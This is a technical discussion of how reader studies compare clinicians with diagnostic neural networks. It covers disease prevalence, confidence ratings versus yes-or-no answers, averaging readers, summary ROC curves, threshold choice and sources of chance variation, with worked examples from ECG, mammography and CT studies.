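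Willis (2012), in *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, studied readers during ordinary clinical work. Radiographers at a UK emergency department put a red dot on X-rays they thought were abnormal, and 26 junior doctors then read the X-rays. Of the X-rays with a dot, 77% were abnormal, compared with 13% of those without. The doctors knew what the dot meant but not how reliable it was.

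| X-rays | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red dot | 77% | 95.8% | 56.0% |
| No dot | 13% | 78.3% | 92.3% |

Willis thinks the doctors were moving along a single ROC curve, because the diagnostic odds ratio was almost the same in both groups (37.3 with a dot and 36.1 without). This is weak evidence, since the interval for the first figure is 3.6 to 101.3, and the pooled counts give 20 rather than 37.

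The doctors' expectations may not explain the whole change. The radiographers chose which X-rays to mark by looking at them, so the marked group probably had more obvious abnormalities and more suspicious-looking normal X-rays. A doctor who ignored the dots, or a network with a fixed threshold, would also have had a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity in that group. Willis found a similar mix of body parts in the two groups, but they could still have differed in how obvious the abnormalities were.

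### Experiments that disagree

In 2003, Gur and colleagues published an experiment in which 14 readers looked for abnormalities on chest X-rays at five levels of prevalence, from 2% to 28%. They found no significant effect of prevalence on the AUC. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2007), Gur, Bandos and colleagues reanalyzed the readers' confidence ratings and found that readers gave higher ratings when the abnormality was rarer. The theory of the rational reader doesn't predict this pattern.

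For lung nodules, the average rating of X-rays without a nodule was 15.4 at a prevalence of 21% and 20.1 at 2%. For X-rays with a nodule, it was 52.6 at 21% and 57.6 at 2%. Because both averages rose by about the same amount as prevalence fell, the readers' ability to separate positives from negatives hardly changed, which fits the stable AUC. But if a fixed cutoff had been used to define a positive answer, the readers would have seemed more willing to call a case positive when disease was rare.

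One possible explanation is that these readers had little way of knowing the prevalence. Boone and colleagues report that the investigators varied it without telling them and asked them to treat the cases as screening tests. *How one block of trials influences the next* offers some support for this explanation. In this large online experiment, volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions, and low prevalence made them more reluctant to call a lesion positive only when they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, the effect disappeared and may have reversed slightly. In that case, people seem to widen their idea of what counts as abnormal when clear examples are scarce.

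The VIPER radiologists knew roughly how common cancer was, and their recall decisions shifted in the expected direction. Radiologists in the clinic also know that cancer is rare. It is therefore plausible that readers adjust their threshold sensibly when they have been told the prevalence or learned it from experience, and less predictably when they have to guess. No experiment has compared all three conditions directly.

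The main exception to the finding that the AUC is stable is a 1996 study by Egglin and Feinstein, who called the problem "context bias." Six radiologists looked for blood clots in images of the lung arteries at prevalences of 20% and 60%. Boone and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% at the higher prevalence, and Gallas and colleagues note that the AUC also differed significantly.

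Egglin and Feinstein's study had only 24 patients and deliberately grouped abnormal cases together, so its result may not apply to sets in random order. Gur's experiment was much larger, but its highest prevalence was only 28%. VIPER extended the range to 45.6% and found no clear effect on the AUC, although its readers knew that cancer was common. The MyoECG reader study had a prevalence of 64.5%, which its readers didn't know. In both respects, it resembles Egglin and Feinstein's study more than the experiments that found a stable AUC. Its cardiologists therefore may not have ranked the ECGs exactly as they would have in a set with few positives.

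### Whether to tell readers about the enrichment

Investigators disagree about whether to tell readers the prevalence. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the researchers told six radiologists that about half of the cases were malignant, reasoning that undisclosed enrichment could distort their thresholds. Without the software's help, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 64.0%. Ding and colleagues withheld the prevalence from the MyoECG cardiologists, who had a sensitivity of 56.9% and a specificity of 78.7%. The informed readers called cases positive more readily, as theory predicts, but the studies differed in disease, test and specialty, so the comparison is very weak evidence that disclosure caused the difference.

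Eight of the 12 studies that Boone and colleagues reviewed withheld the prevalence from readers. None tested whether disclosing it would have changed the results.

Several experiments have given readers different expectations about identical cases. Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, showed 13 trainee radiologists the same ten videos of the inside of the colon, five of them with a polyp, on three occasions. Before each viewing, the researchers told the trainees that the prevalence of polyps in the source population was 20%, 50% or 80%. The trainees found 71%, 86% and 75% of the polyps respectively. The rise from 71% to 86% was statistically significant, but sensitivity fell at a stated prevalence of 80%, and two difficult videos probably account for most of the differences.

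A patient's history can have a similar effect. Littlefair and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, gave 33 radiologists the same 47 chest X-rays with different background stories. Specificity was lower when the radiologists believed the patients had previously had cancer than when they believed the patients were applying for visas. The researchers found no other significant differences. In *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists behavior*, radiologists also examined normal images for longer when they expected more abnormal ones.

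These experiments suggest that disclosing the prevalence usually has a modest effect, but a change of threshold can matter a great deal when a study reports plain accuracy. Suppose the bell-curve model describes the MyoECG cardiologists. If they had known the prevalence and chosen the threshold that gave the most correct answers, their sensitivity would have risen to about 86% and their specificity would have fallen to about 45%. Their accuracy would have been about 72% instead of 64.6%, and the network's lead would have shrunk from 18 points to 11, even though they would have been no better at reading ECGs.

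Real cardiologists wouldn't adjust perfectly, and the VIPER radiologists adjusted much less than an ideal reader would. The calculation also treats six people as one average reader. Still, it shows that a substantial part of a gap in accuracy could come from where clinicians set their threshold.

Telling readers the prevalence makes this kind of comparison fairer, but readers who adapt to an enriched set will have a sensitivity and specificity that don't apply in the clinic. Readers who don't know the prevalence may stay closer to their usual habits, or they may notice the many positives and start guessing. Whether readers know the prevalence probably matters less if the main result is an AUC. In either case, a paper should state exactly what the investigators told the readers.

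### Evidence from ECGs

Experiments on ECG interpretation have mostly varied the information about individual patients, not the prevalence of disease in the set. In *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, 30 medical students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists read the same ten ECGs, each with a history that suggested the correct diagnosis, a history that suggested the most plausible alternative, or no history. According to the summary in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a correct history improved accuracy and a misleading one could reduce it, especially among junior doctors.

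Guo and colleagues had 14 trainees and five cardiologists read 50 difficult ECGs without clinical information, then again two weeks later with it. Accuracy rose from 24.3% to 30.9% among the trainees and from 46.8% to 51.2% among the cardiologists, though with only five cardiologists the second increase could easily be due to chance. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, 176 students and residents improved only slightly when they answered the same questions a second time with a short description of each patient.

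A history works partly by changing how likely a diagnosis seems before the doctor looks at the tracing. Prevalence does the same, so these experiments make a prevalence effect on ECG readers plausible. They can't be used to estimate its size, because a history points to a diagnosis in a particular patient, while knowing that half of a set is positive doesn't help a reader tell which tracings are positive.

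The results from mammography may not transfer fully to ECG interpretation. Radiologists search a large image for a small abnormality, and they may miss some cancers at low prevalence because they don't look at them for long enough. A 12-lead ECG is easier to inspect completely, so the effect of prevalence on search could be weaker. Its effect on the threshold for calling a case positive could be stronger for conditions such as cardiomyopathy, for which cardiologists have no established ECG threshold. Investigators could test this by randomly assigning cardiologists to two groups that read the same ECGs, mixed with many other positives for one group and many other negatives for the other, and telling half of each group the prevalence.

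## Rating scales and yes-or-no answers

If a study records only yes or no, two equally skilled cardiologists can get different results because one is more willing to call an ECG positive. This problem usually doesn't affect a network, because investigators can plot a whole ROC curve from its scores. The answer format can therefore create a gap in measured performance between cardiologists and a network, even when the cases are typical of ordinary practice.

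### How answers become a curve

A yes-or-no question produces one operating point, while a five-point confidence scale produces four, because investigators can set the cutoff for a positive answer at any of the four boundaries between ratings.

The reader in Hanley and McNeil's CT example gave a rating of 5 to 33 of the 51 abnormal images and 2 of the 58 normal ones. If only a 5 counts as positive, sensitivity is 33/51, or 0.65, and specificity is 56/58, or 0.97. Counting 4s as well adds 11 positives from each group, which raises sensitivity to 0.86 and lowers specificity to 0.78.

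| Ratings counted as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The empirical ROC curve joins these four points with straight lines. It runs from the corner where the reader calls nothing positive to the corner where the reader calls everything positive. The area under the curve is 0.893, the same as the result of counting pairs.

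A scale from 0 to 100 works the same way but allows up to 100 thresholds. Researchers sometimes use fewer. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* describes moving the cutoff from 10 to 90 in steps of ten. However, you can't tell from a rating of 40 what the reader would do about the patient. One cardiologist might order a heart scan at 40 and another only at 70.

The VIPER mammography experiment solved this problem with a two-stage scale. Gallas and colleagues had radiologists decide whether to recall each patient, then score the likelihood of cancer on a 101-point scale. All recalled cases ranked above all cases not recalled, giving 202 levels. A threshold between the two halves reproduces the recall decisions exactly, so the radiologist's clinical operating point always lies on the empirical curve. An ECG study could do the same by asking cardiologists whether they would order a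 scan and then asking for a score.

### The area under a single point

Some papers report an AUC for readers who only answered yes or no. This is the area under the two straight lines that join a reader's single operating point to the corners (0,0) and (1,1) of the ROC plot. It always equals balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

Counting pairs proves this. Let *Se* be sensitivity and *Sp* specificity, and pick one positive and one negative at random. The positive ranks higher only if the reader says yes to it and no to the negative, which has probability *Se* × *Sp*. The two tie if the reader gives both the same answer, which has probability *Se*(1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*)*Sp*. Counting ties as half gives:

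AUC = *Se* × *Sp* + ½[*Se*(1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*)*Sp*] = ½(*Se* + *Sp*)

The same result follows from geometry. If *f* is 1 − *Sp*, the region under the lines consists of a triangle of area ½*f* × *Se* and a trapezoid of area ½(1 − *f*)(*Se* + 1). These add up to ½(*Se* + 1 − *f*), which equals ½(*Se* + *Sp*).

The last column of the table therefore shows what Hanley and McNeil's reader would have scored with yes-or-no answers. The best result is 0.82, below the 0.893 from the full scale, although the reader and the images are the same. Yes-or-no answers turn many correctly ranked pairs into ties, and each of these pairs then counts as half a point instead of one.

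### The cost of answering yes or no

The bell-curve model gives a more general estimate of this loss. Suppose a reader's suspicion has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with an average of 0 in negatives and *d* in positives. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

For an AUC of 0.80, *d* is 1.19. If the reader says yes whenever suspicion is above the halfway point of 0.595, sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(0.595), or 0.72, and the area under the ROC curve through that single point is also 0.72. A stricter reader with 95% specificity has a threshold of 1.645, which gives a sensitivity of 1 − Φ(1.645 − 1.19), or about 0.32, and an area of 0.64.

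A network with the same ability would have an AUC of 0.80 on its continuous output. It would appear to beat the first reader by 0.08 and the second by 0.16, even though all three rank patients equally well. Even a coarse scale of five ratings would remove most of this gap. With evenly spaced cutoffs, 0.8 standard deviations apart and centered on the halfway point, the reader's empirical AUC would be 0.79.

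VIPER's two-stage scale makes it possible to measure the loss in real readers. In its ten combinations of study and image type, the radiologists' balanced accuracy was 0.05 to 0.11 lower than their AUC. Comparing their recall decisions with a network's AUC would have given the network an unfair advantage of about that size.

The six MyoECG cardiologists answered yes or no, with a balanced accuracy of 0.68. If the bell-curve model applies and the six are treated as one average reader, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75. Ding and colleagues compared the cardiologists' accuracy with the network's accuracy. Comparing the cardiologists' 0.68 with one of the network's AUCs instead would exaggerate the difference.

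### A CT study with yes-or-no answers on both sides

Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, compared commercial software with four radiologists on 229 CT scans of the chest and abdomen. For compression fractures of the spine, the radiologists' AUCs were 0.55 to 0.60 and the software's was 0.943. The radiologists gave only yes-or-no answers, which may explain much of this gap.

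But the researchers also reduced the software's output to yes or no. A fifth radiologist read its measurements and recorded each of 16 findings as present or absent, as for the human readers. All five AUCs are therefore balanced accuracies, and the software had no advantage from a continuous score.

The radiologists' threshold is a better explanation. Their reported AUCs and confidence intervals fit exactly if they found 10, 5, 6 and 5 of 50 fractures and raised no false alarms. If so, their sensitivity was between 10% and 20% and their specificity was 100%. (The paper lists 51 scans with fractures, so one may have been left out of the calculation.)

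It is hard to judge from such a strict threshold how well the radiologists could have ranked the scans. Suppose their true specificity was 98.3%, about the lowest value reasonably consistent with no false alarms in 178 scans. With an average sensitivity of 13%, the bell-curve model gives an AUC of about 0.76, and a higher true specificity would raise it. If the software's threshold was near the middle, its AUC would be about 0.99. The gap would then be 0.23 or less, compared with 0.38 between the software's reported AUC and the radiologists' average. This is a rough calculation, because it infers a whole curve from one point at its extreme edge.

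The radiologists may also have seen some of the fractures and not thought them worth reporting. For low bone density in the spine, their AUCs of 0.504 to 0.513 imply that they reported it in only about 1% to 3% of the scans that had it. Failure to see it is unlikely to explain so low a rate. The software applied fixed cutoffs to its measurements, such as a vertebral deformity of more than 25%, while the radiologists judged by eye and measured by hand. For kidney masses, which a radiologist would rarely leave out of a report, the radiologists' AUCs were 0.949 to 0.967 and the software's was 0.778.

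Requiring yes-or-no answers from both the networks and the clinicians removes one source of unfairness but leaves another, which is that readers may use different thresholds. Two readers with the same ROC curve can have different balanced accuracies if one uses a threshold near the middle and the other uses a strict one.

### What happens when a task is hard

Ratings help only if readers spread them over the scale. When a condition is nearly invisible on an ECG, a cardiologist may give most tracings the lowest rating.

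Suppose a cardiologist using a scale from 0 to 100 rates 80 of 100 positives and 95 of 100 negatives at 0. Of the 10,000 positive-negative pairs, 7,600 are ties at 0. In another 1,900, only the positive is rated above 0, and in 400, only the negative is. In the remaining 100 pairs, both are rated above 0. The AUC would be 0.58 if the cardiologist ranked all 100 of these pairs correctly and 0.57 if they ranked them all incorrectly. Although the scale has 101 levels, the AUC is almost the same as the balanced accuracy of a yes-or-no answer, 0.575.

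Investigators can try to recover the missing part of the curve by assuming that ratings follow some distribution, usually two bell curves, and using the observed points to estimate its shape. In this example, fitting two bell curves of equal width to the point where ratings rise above 0 would give an AUC of about 0.71. But that point has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the curve over the other 95% of the graph's width would come from the assumption rather than the cardiologist's answers.

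This happened in a study of CT colonography, a scan for growths in the colon called polyps. Ten radiologists read scans from 107 patients, with and without software that marked possible polyps. They were supposed to score likely polyps from 25 to 100 and give a lower score to abnormalities that were probably something else. But Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) report in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* that the radiologists scored only what they believed to be polyps. The researchers had to enter a zero for all the other patients, and zero became the most common score for every radiologist they examined closely.

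Only 15% to 47% of the patients affected the shape of the fitted curve, depending on the radiologist. The table shows AUCs for three radiologists reading without the software.

| Radiologist | Counting pairs | Standard bell-curve fit | "Proper" bell-curve fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.641 |

The "proper" method rules out curves that dip below the diagonal line that represents guessing. For the second radiologist, the choice of method changed the AUC by more than 0.2. For another radiologist, who made no false alarms, the standard method could not fit a curve.

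A few false alarms could also change the fitted AUC a lot, and in the wrong direction. One radiologist, reading with the software, made two false alarms, rated 40 and 50, and had a fitted AUC of 0.84. When Mallett and colleagues changed both ratings to 70, making the mistakes more confident, the AUC rose to 0.96. An AUC calculated by counting pairs can't rise this way, because raising a negative's rating can only turn wins into ties or losses. Mallett and colleagues chose five of the ten radiologists to illustrate these problems, so the typical case may be less extreme.

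Fitting a curve can also help correct the yes-or-no penalty. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, compared radiologists with a publicly available algorithm on 119 mammogram images with cancer and 271 without. The radiologists' recall decisions had an average sensitivity of 0.763 and specificity of 0.768. Straight lines through this point give an AUC of 0.766, below the algorithm's 0.789. The researchers instead assumed that the radiologists' curve had the same general shape as the algorithm's, which gave the radiologists an AUC of 0.847, above the algorithm's.

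The fitted curve probably led to the right conclusion in this case, that the radiologists did better. At a specificity of 0.70, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 0.723, so the radiologists were better on both measures. This comparison uses only observed operating points, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about the rest of the radiologists' curve. The exact figure of 0.847 is much less certain than the conclusion.

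Published papers often don't give enough detail to check for these problems. Dendumrongsup and colleagues found that only three of the 51 reader studies they reviewed described how the ratings were distributed. Thirty showed an ROC curve, but only four of these showed the data points underlying it. Two of those four had no data in the right-hand quarter of the graph.

### The case against confidence scores

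Difficulties with colonography led some of the same researchers to argue for a different measure. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, object that radiologists don't use confidence scores consistently. They cite a study in which radiologists gave ten different meanings for "high confidence," including a clear image, an obvious finding and a familiar finding. In their own data, larger polyps got higher scores, so the scores may have partly measured size.

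Gur, Rockette and Bandos (2007), in *"Binary" and "Non-Binary" Detection Tasks*, argue that some findings are naturally yes-or-no. A radiologist who spots air around a collapsed lung usually knows it immediately, and one who misses it has no suspicion to rate. In one of their studies, seven readers who had been specifically asked during training to spread their ratings scored four abnormalities from 0 to 100. On average, 95% of ratings for collapsed lungs and 87% for rib fractures were below 11 or above 89, compared with 64% for lung nodules.

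They also simulated studies with 40 positives and 40 negatives and found that yes-or-no answers often gave a more precise result than ratings. For readers with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the estimated AUC was 0.043 with yes-or-no answers and 0.055 with ratings whose "yes" and "no" ranges overlapped moderately. The ratings also lowered the AUC by about 0.046 on average.

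However, the simulation assumes that ratings contain no information about whether the patient is ill beyond the reader's yes or no, so a confident yes is no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Ratings can then only add noise, and the simulation shows the effect of this assumption without testing whether it is true. The assumption is plausible for a collapsed lung but much less so for cardiomyopathy on an ECG, where a cardiologist has to weigh several weak signs and might well be right more often when more suspicious.

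Halligan and colleagues propose comparing tests by net benefit, which uses sensitivity and specificity at a threshold that doctors would use:

net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1 / *W*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Here *p* is prevalence and *W* is the largest number of extra false alarms worth accepting to find one more patient with the disease. Suppose a network has a sensitivity 0.10 higher than cardiologists' and a specificity 0.05 lower, and *W* is 3. At 50% prevalence, the net benefit of using the network is 0.10 − 0.05/3, or 0.083. At 3% prevalence, it is −0.44, because there are 32 healthy people for each patient with the disease. If *W* is 1 and prevalence is 50%, net benefit is twice the change in balanced accuracy.

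The main difficulty is choosing *W*. Halligan and colleagues set it to 3 in a study of polyps, after consulting other doctors. A later survey found that patients and health professionals would accept 2,250 false alarms to find one more cancer. With such different values, the same sensitivities and specificities could lead to opposite recommendations.

### The case for ratings

Metz argues in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* that an ROC curve describes a test more fully than a single pair of values because it shows every combination of sensitivity and specificity the test can provide. Mastrianni and colleagues add two reasons that apply to human readers: people can distinguish several levels of suspicion, and their thresholds vary with the person, the prevalence of disease and how serious they consider each kind of mistake. If one cardiologist has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity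 of 0.90, and another has 0.80 and 0.70, we can't tell from their yes-or-no answers whether they differ in skill or only in caution.

There is also some evidence that ratings and clinical decisions reflect the same ability. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *Binary and multi-category ratings*, compared radiologists' yes-or-no operating points with ROC curves from their ratings of the same kind of examination. On average, the points were only 0.016 from the curves (95% interval −0.021 to 0.063). But even when a reader's yes-or-no point lies on their ratings curve, the area calculated from that point alone is smaller than the area under the full curve.

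A finer scale can also make results more precise. *Rating scales for observer performance studies* (Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz, 2010) compared a nine-point scale with BI-RADS, the standard categories for reporting mammograms. The two gave similar AUCs, but the confidence intervals were substantially narrower with the nine-point scale. Two of the eight radiologists had used only three of the BI-RADS categories, as some do in ordinary practice. The narrower intervals seem to conflict with the simulations by Gur, Rockette and Bandos, but the radiologists' finer ratings probably did contain information about which women had cancer.

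Ratings may be especially useful when readers do only slightly better than chance. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists scored 160 images, including earlier mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. For the earlier mammograms with visible signs, the average AUC was 0.60 in the first round and 0.61 in a second round about seven weeks later. In the bell-curve model, a reader with an AUC of 0.60 who instead answered yes or no with 95% specificity would have an AUC of only 0.52, which could easily be mistaken for guessing in a small study.

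Many of the problems in the colonography study came from how it collected ratings. The radiologists had to search the whole colon and score each polyp, so patients in whom they found nothing got no score. In VIPER, readers had to give every case one score, after an explanation of the scale and four supervised practice cases. Gallas and colleagues report that these scores covered the whole ROC curve "without gaps." An ECG study can use VIPER's approach more easily than the colonography study could, since the question is usually about the whole tracing. Cardiologists could still give nearly every ECG the same score, so investigators should publish the distribution of ratings and the empirical curve.

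## Comparing a group of clinicians with one network

A network has one ROC curve, but a reader study gives a separate result for each clinician. To compare them, investigators usually combine the clinicians' results into a single point or number, and the method they use can determine whether the network or the clinicians appear to perform better. They also have to allow for chance, because another group of equally qualified clinicians would have given somewhat different answers.

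### Why the average reader falls below the curve

Studies usually summarize a group of readers by averaging their sensitivities and, separately, their specificities. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) cites a systematic review that found these averages, or measures derived from them, in at least 70% of publications comparing clinicians with AI.

Suppose a cautious cardiologist has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, and a more liberal one has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60. In the bell-curve model, both lie on the same ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.86, so they distinguish patients with and without the condition equally well and differ only in threshold. Their sensitivity and specificity both average 0.75, but at a specificity of 0.75 their shared curve has a sensitivity of 0.805. A network with the same curve would therefore seem to find five or six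 more of every 100 patients with the condition than the cardiologists' average.

When readers operate at different points on the same ROC curve, the average of their points lies below the curve. For two readers, the average is the midpoint of the straight line between their points, which runs below the curve because the curve bulges toward the upper left corner. The curve has this shape because a sensible reader calls the most suspicious ECGs positive first. Its slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of the ECGs at that threshold, so the curve gets flatter as the threshold becomes more lenient and the reader calls less suspicious ECGs positive. With more than two readers, the average lies inside the shape formed by their points, which is also below the curve.

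The shortfall grows quickly as the readers' thresholds spread out. Two readers on the same curve with specificities of 0.98 and 0.30 would have sensitivities of 0.30 and 0.98, respectively. Their average sensitivity and specificity would both be 0.64, but the curve has a sensitivity of 0.88 at a specificity of 0.64.

If a hospital sent each ECG to one of the first two cardiologists at random, its overall sensitivity and specificity would both be exactly 0.75, which is the average point. The average therefore describes the service patients would get from cardiologists who disagree about where to set the threshold. A network with one consistent threshold could improve on that service, but so could the cardiologists if they agreed on a threshold in the middle. They would then reach about 0.78 on both measures, so the average understates how well they can read the ECGs.

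### Summary ROC curves

Researchers who combine several published studies of one diagnostic test have the same problem, because each study may have used a different threshold. They deal with it by fitting a summary ROC curve through the studies' operating points. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose doing this for readers, treating each reader as a study. The software needs only the number of positive and negative cases that each reader got right and wrong.

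The model they used assumes that the curve has this form, with a single unknown value θ:

sensitivity = (1 − specificity)^θ

The area under such a curve is 1 / (1 + θ), so a smaller θ means better readers. The fitted area can be compared with the network's AUC.

They applied the method to several well-known comparisons from 2017 to 2020. These are now of historical interest as results about AI, but they show how much the choice of summary matters. The table gives 95% intervals where available.

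| Task | Network's AUC | Clinicians' summary AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Any abnormality on knee MRI | 0.937 (0.895–0.980) | 0.953 (0.937–0.969) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-ray | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, 22 dermatologists decided whether lesions needed a biopsy. The original paper plotted their average sensitivity and specificity as a point, which fell below the network's curve. Using the shape of that curve as a guide, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer judged that only four of the 22 had done worse than this "average" dermatologist. On the summary curve, the dermatologists performed better than the network.

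The knee MRI result didn't change, since the original paper had also found no significant difference. For the chest X-rays, the network still did better, but the evidence for its advantage became much weaker. The original paper had reported that the network's F1 score was significantly better than the average of four radiologists. With four readers and only about 60 cases of pneumonia, the interval for the radiologists' summary AUC easily includes the network's 0.77.

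The figures are approximate because, for most of the studies, including all three in the table, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each reader's sensitivity and specificity by eye from published graphs. The dermatologists' curve runs close to the upper left corner of the plot, where small misreadings can matter.

The assumed shape of the curve is a bigger problem when readers use similar thresholds. The two invented cardiologists share a binormal ROC curve with an AUC of 0.86. Fitting the formula above to the cautious one alone gives θ = ln 0.60 / ln 0.10 = 0.22 and an AUC of 0.82. Fitting it to the liberal one gives an AUC of 0.90, and fitting it to both together gives about 0.86. A panel of only cautious cardiologists would therefore look worse than it is, because most of the curve would be extrapolated from one end.

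A simple average is badly misleading when readers' thresholds are far apart, which is also when the data can support a fitted summary curve. When the thresholds are close together, the curve is mostly guesswork, but the average does little harm.

The method also probably makes the clinicians' interval too narrow. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer say that it automatically accounts for variation among both readers and cases. But software for combining studies treats each study's patients as separate, whereas readers in the same experiment usually see the same patients. In the knee study, the clinicians' interval is 0.032 wide and the network's is 0.085. Averaging several readers should narrow the interval somewhat, but it can't remove the chance variation in which scans they all read.

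### Comparing without a fitted curve

Investigators can avoid extrapolation by setting the network's threshold so that its specificity matches the readers', then comparing sensitivities, as Hannun and colleagues did for heart rhythms.

In *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (2026), Peeters, Obreja and colleagues used this approach to compare the best system from an open competition with 65 radiologists. The radiologists judged a sample of 300 lung nodules, 100 of them malignant. The system correctly classified 12% more of the malignant nodules at the radiologists' specificity and produced 20% fewer false positives at their sensitivity. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* describes a similar comparison for prostate MRI, in which AI detected 6.8% more of the significant cancers at the radiologists' specificity of 57.7%.

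Peeters and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.78 for the system and 0.70 for the radiologists, who sorted nodules into low, intermediate and high risk. If the 0.70 was calculated from these three categories, the coarse scale explains part of the gap. In the bell-curve model, with two evenly placed cutoffs one standard deviation apart, readers who score 0.70 this way would have an AUC of about 0.73 on a fine scale. The comparison at matched specificity avoids this problem because it uses a cutoff the radiologists applied.

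However, matching the network to the group's average specificity brings back the averaging problem. In the example of the two cardiologists, the average specificity is 0.75. At that specificity, an equally skilled network has a sensitivity of 0.805, while the cardiologists' average sensitivity is 0.75. Matching the network to each reader separately solves this problem. The network's sensitivity is 0.60 at the cautious cardiologist's specificity of 0.90, and 0.90 at the liberal cardiologist's specificity of 0.60. These equal the cardiologists' own sensitivities, so the average difference is zero.

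Balanced accuracy is simpler, and it at least gives positives and negatives equal weight. This matters when most patients are ill, as in *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026), where 86.5% of the 959 patients had significant cancer.

| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| Specificity | 20.9% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 58% | 64% |

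The radiologists had higher accuracy but lower balanced accuracy than the software. The two AUCs were 0.763 and 0.739, a difference well within what chance could produce, so much of the disagreement between the two measures probably comes from the radiologists' more lenient threshold. Balanced accuracy also has the averaging problem. Each of the two invented cardiologists has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, while a network at the middle of the same curve has 0.78.

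If readers rated their suspicion on a scale, investigators can average whole ROC curves. Gallas and colleagues did this in VIPER by averaging the radiologists' curves along lines perpendicular to the diagonal. They point out that the area under the resulting curve equals the average of the individual AUCs.

Pooling all the readers' ratings into one ROC curve is a mistake. Suppose one cardiologist rates a positive at 90 and a negative at 70, and another rates a positive at 40 and a negative at 10. Each has ranked the positive above the negative, for an AUC of 1. In the pooled ratings, the second cardiologist's positive (40) falls below the first one's negative (70), so one of the four positive-negative pairs is ranked wrongly and the AUC drops to 0.75. The original DMIST trial pooled its radiologists' scores this way, which can bias an AUC downward, according to Gallas and colleagues.

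Mastrianni and colleagues avoided averaging in one of their analyses by using a single radiologist, but one person's result is weak evidence about radiologists in general. Dendumrongsup and colleagues found that only six of the 30 studies that showed an ROC curve included one for each reader. Publishing every reader's operating point and, where there are ratings, every reader's curve would let others redo the comparison however they thought right.

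### Fixing the network's threshold

Any comparison of sensitivity, specificity or balanced accuracy needs a threshold for the network. If investigators choose it after seeing the network's scores and the correct answers on the test cases, they will tend to pick one that performs better on those cases than it would on new ones.

In the nine-ECG example, lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.50 raises the network's balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.775, the highest value any threshold gives on these ECGs. Nine patients are too few to tell whether 0.50 is really a better threshold.

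Choosing the threshold after seeing the results inflates a network's balanced accuracy, even if its scores are random. With 50 positive and 50 negative ECGs, the balanced accuracy of a random network will average 0.50 if the threshold is set in advance, but about 0.56 if the investigators try every threshold and report the best. The cardiologists get no such benefit, because they give their answers without seeing the reference standard.

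Researchers should therefore set the network's threshold using data from patients who are not in the reader study. Ideally, those patients would also resemble the ones doctors would use the network on, because a threshold that works for one group may not work for another, as with the *CODE-II* network.

When a program runs at a preset threshold, it may have higher specificity but lower sensitivity than the clinicians, or the reverse. In a British study from 2023, 552 readers and a commercial program judged 120 challenging mammography cases. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* reports that the program had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 89% at the developer's threshold, against 90% and 76% for the readers. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* reports that the program had 91% and 77% when the threshold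 was moved to match the readers. The change reduced the program's lead in balanced accuracy from 3.5 points to one point.

Results at the developer's threshold show what a clinic would get by installing the program as sold. The matched threshold is better for comparing the program's ability with the readers'. Matching uses the test cases but doesn't search for the best result, so the risk of overstating the program's performance is much smaller. Investigators who bootstrap an interval should repeat the matching in every resample, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the threshold.

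### Chance variation in readers and cases

Suppose investigators repeated a reader study with new ECGs and new cardiologists. The gap between the network and the cardiologists' average AUC would change for three reasons:

- Some cardiologists are better than others, so the average depends on who takes part.
- Some sets of ECGs suit the network better than they suit cardiologists in general.
- A particular set may suit one cardiologist better than another, and cardiologists are not perfectly consistent. Statisticians call this the interaction between readers and cases, and it includes random noise.

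If *R*, *C* and *I* are the variances from these three sources and *J* is the number of readers, then:

variance of the gap = *R*/*J* + *C* + *I*/*J*

More readers reduce *R*/*J* and *I*/*J* but not *C*, because everyone reads the same ECGs. More ECGs reduce *C* and *I* but not *R*.

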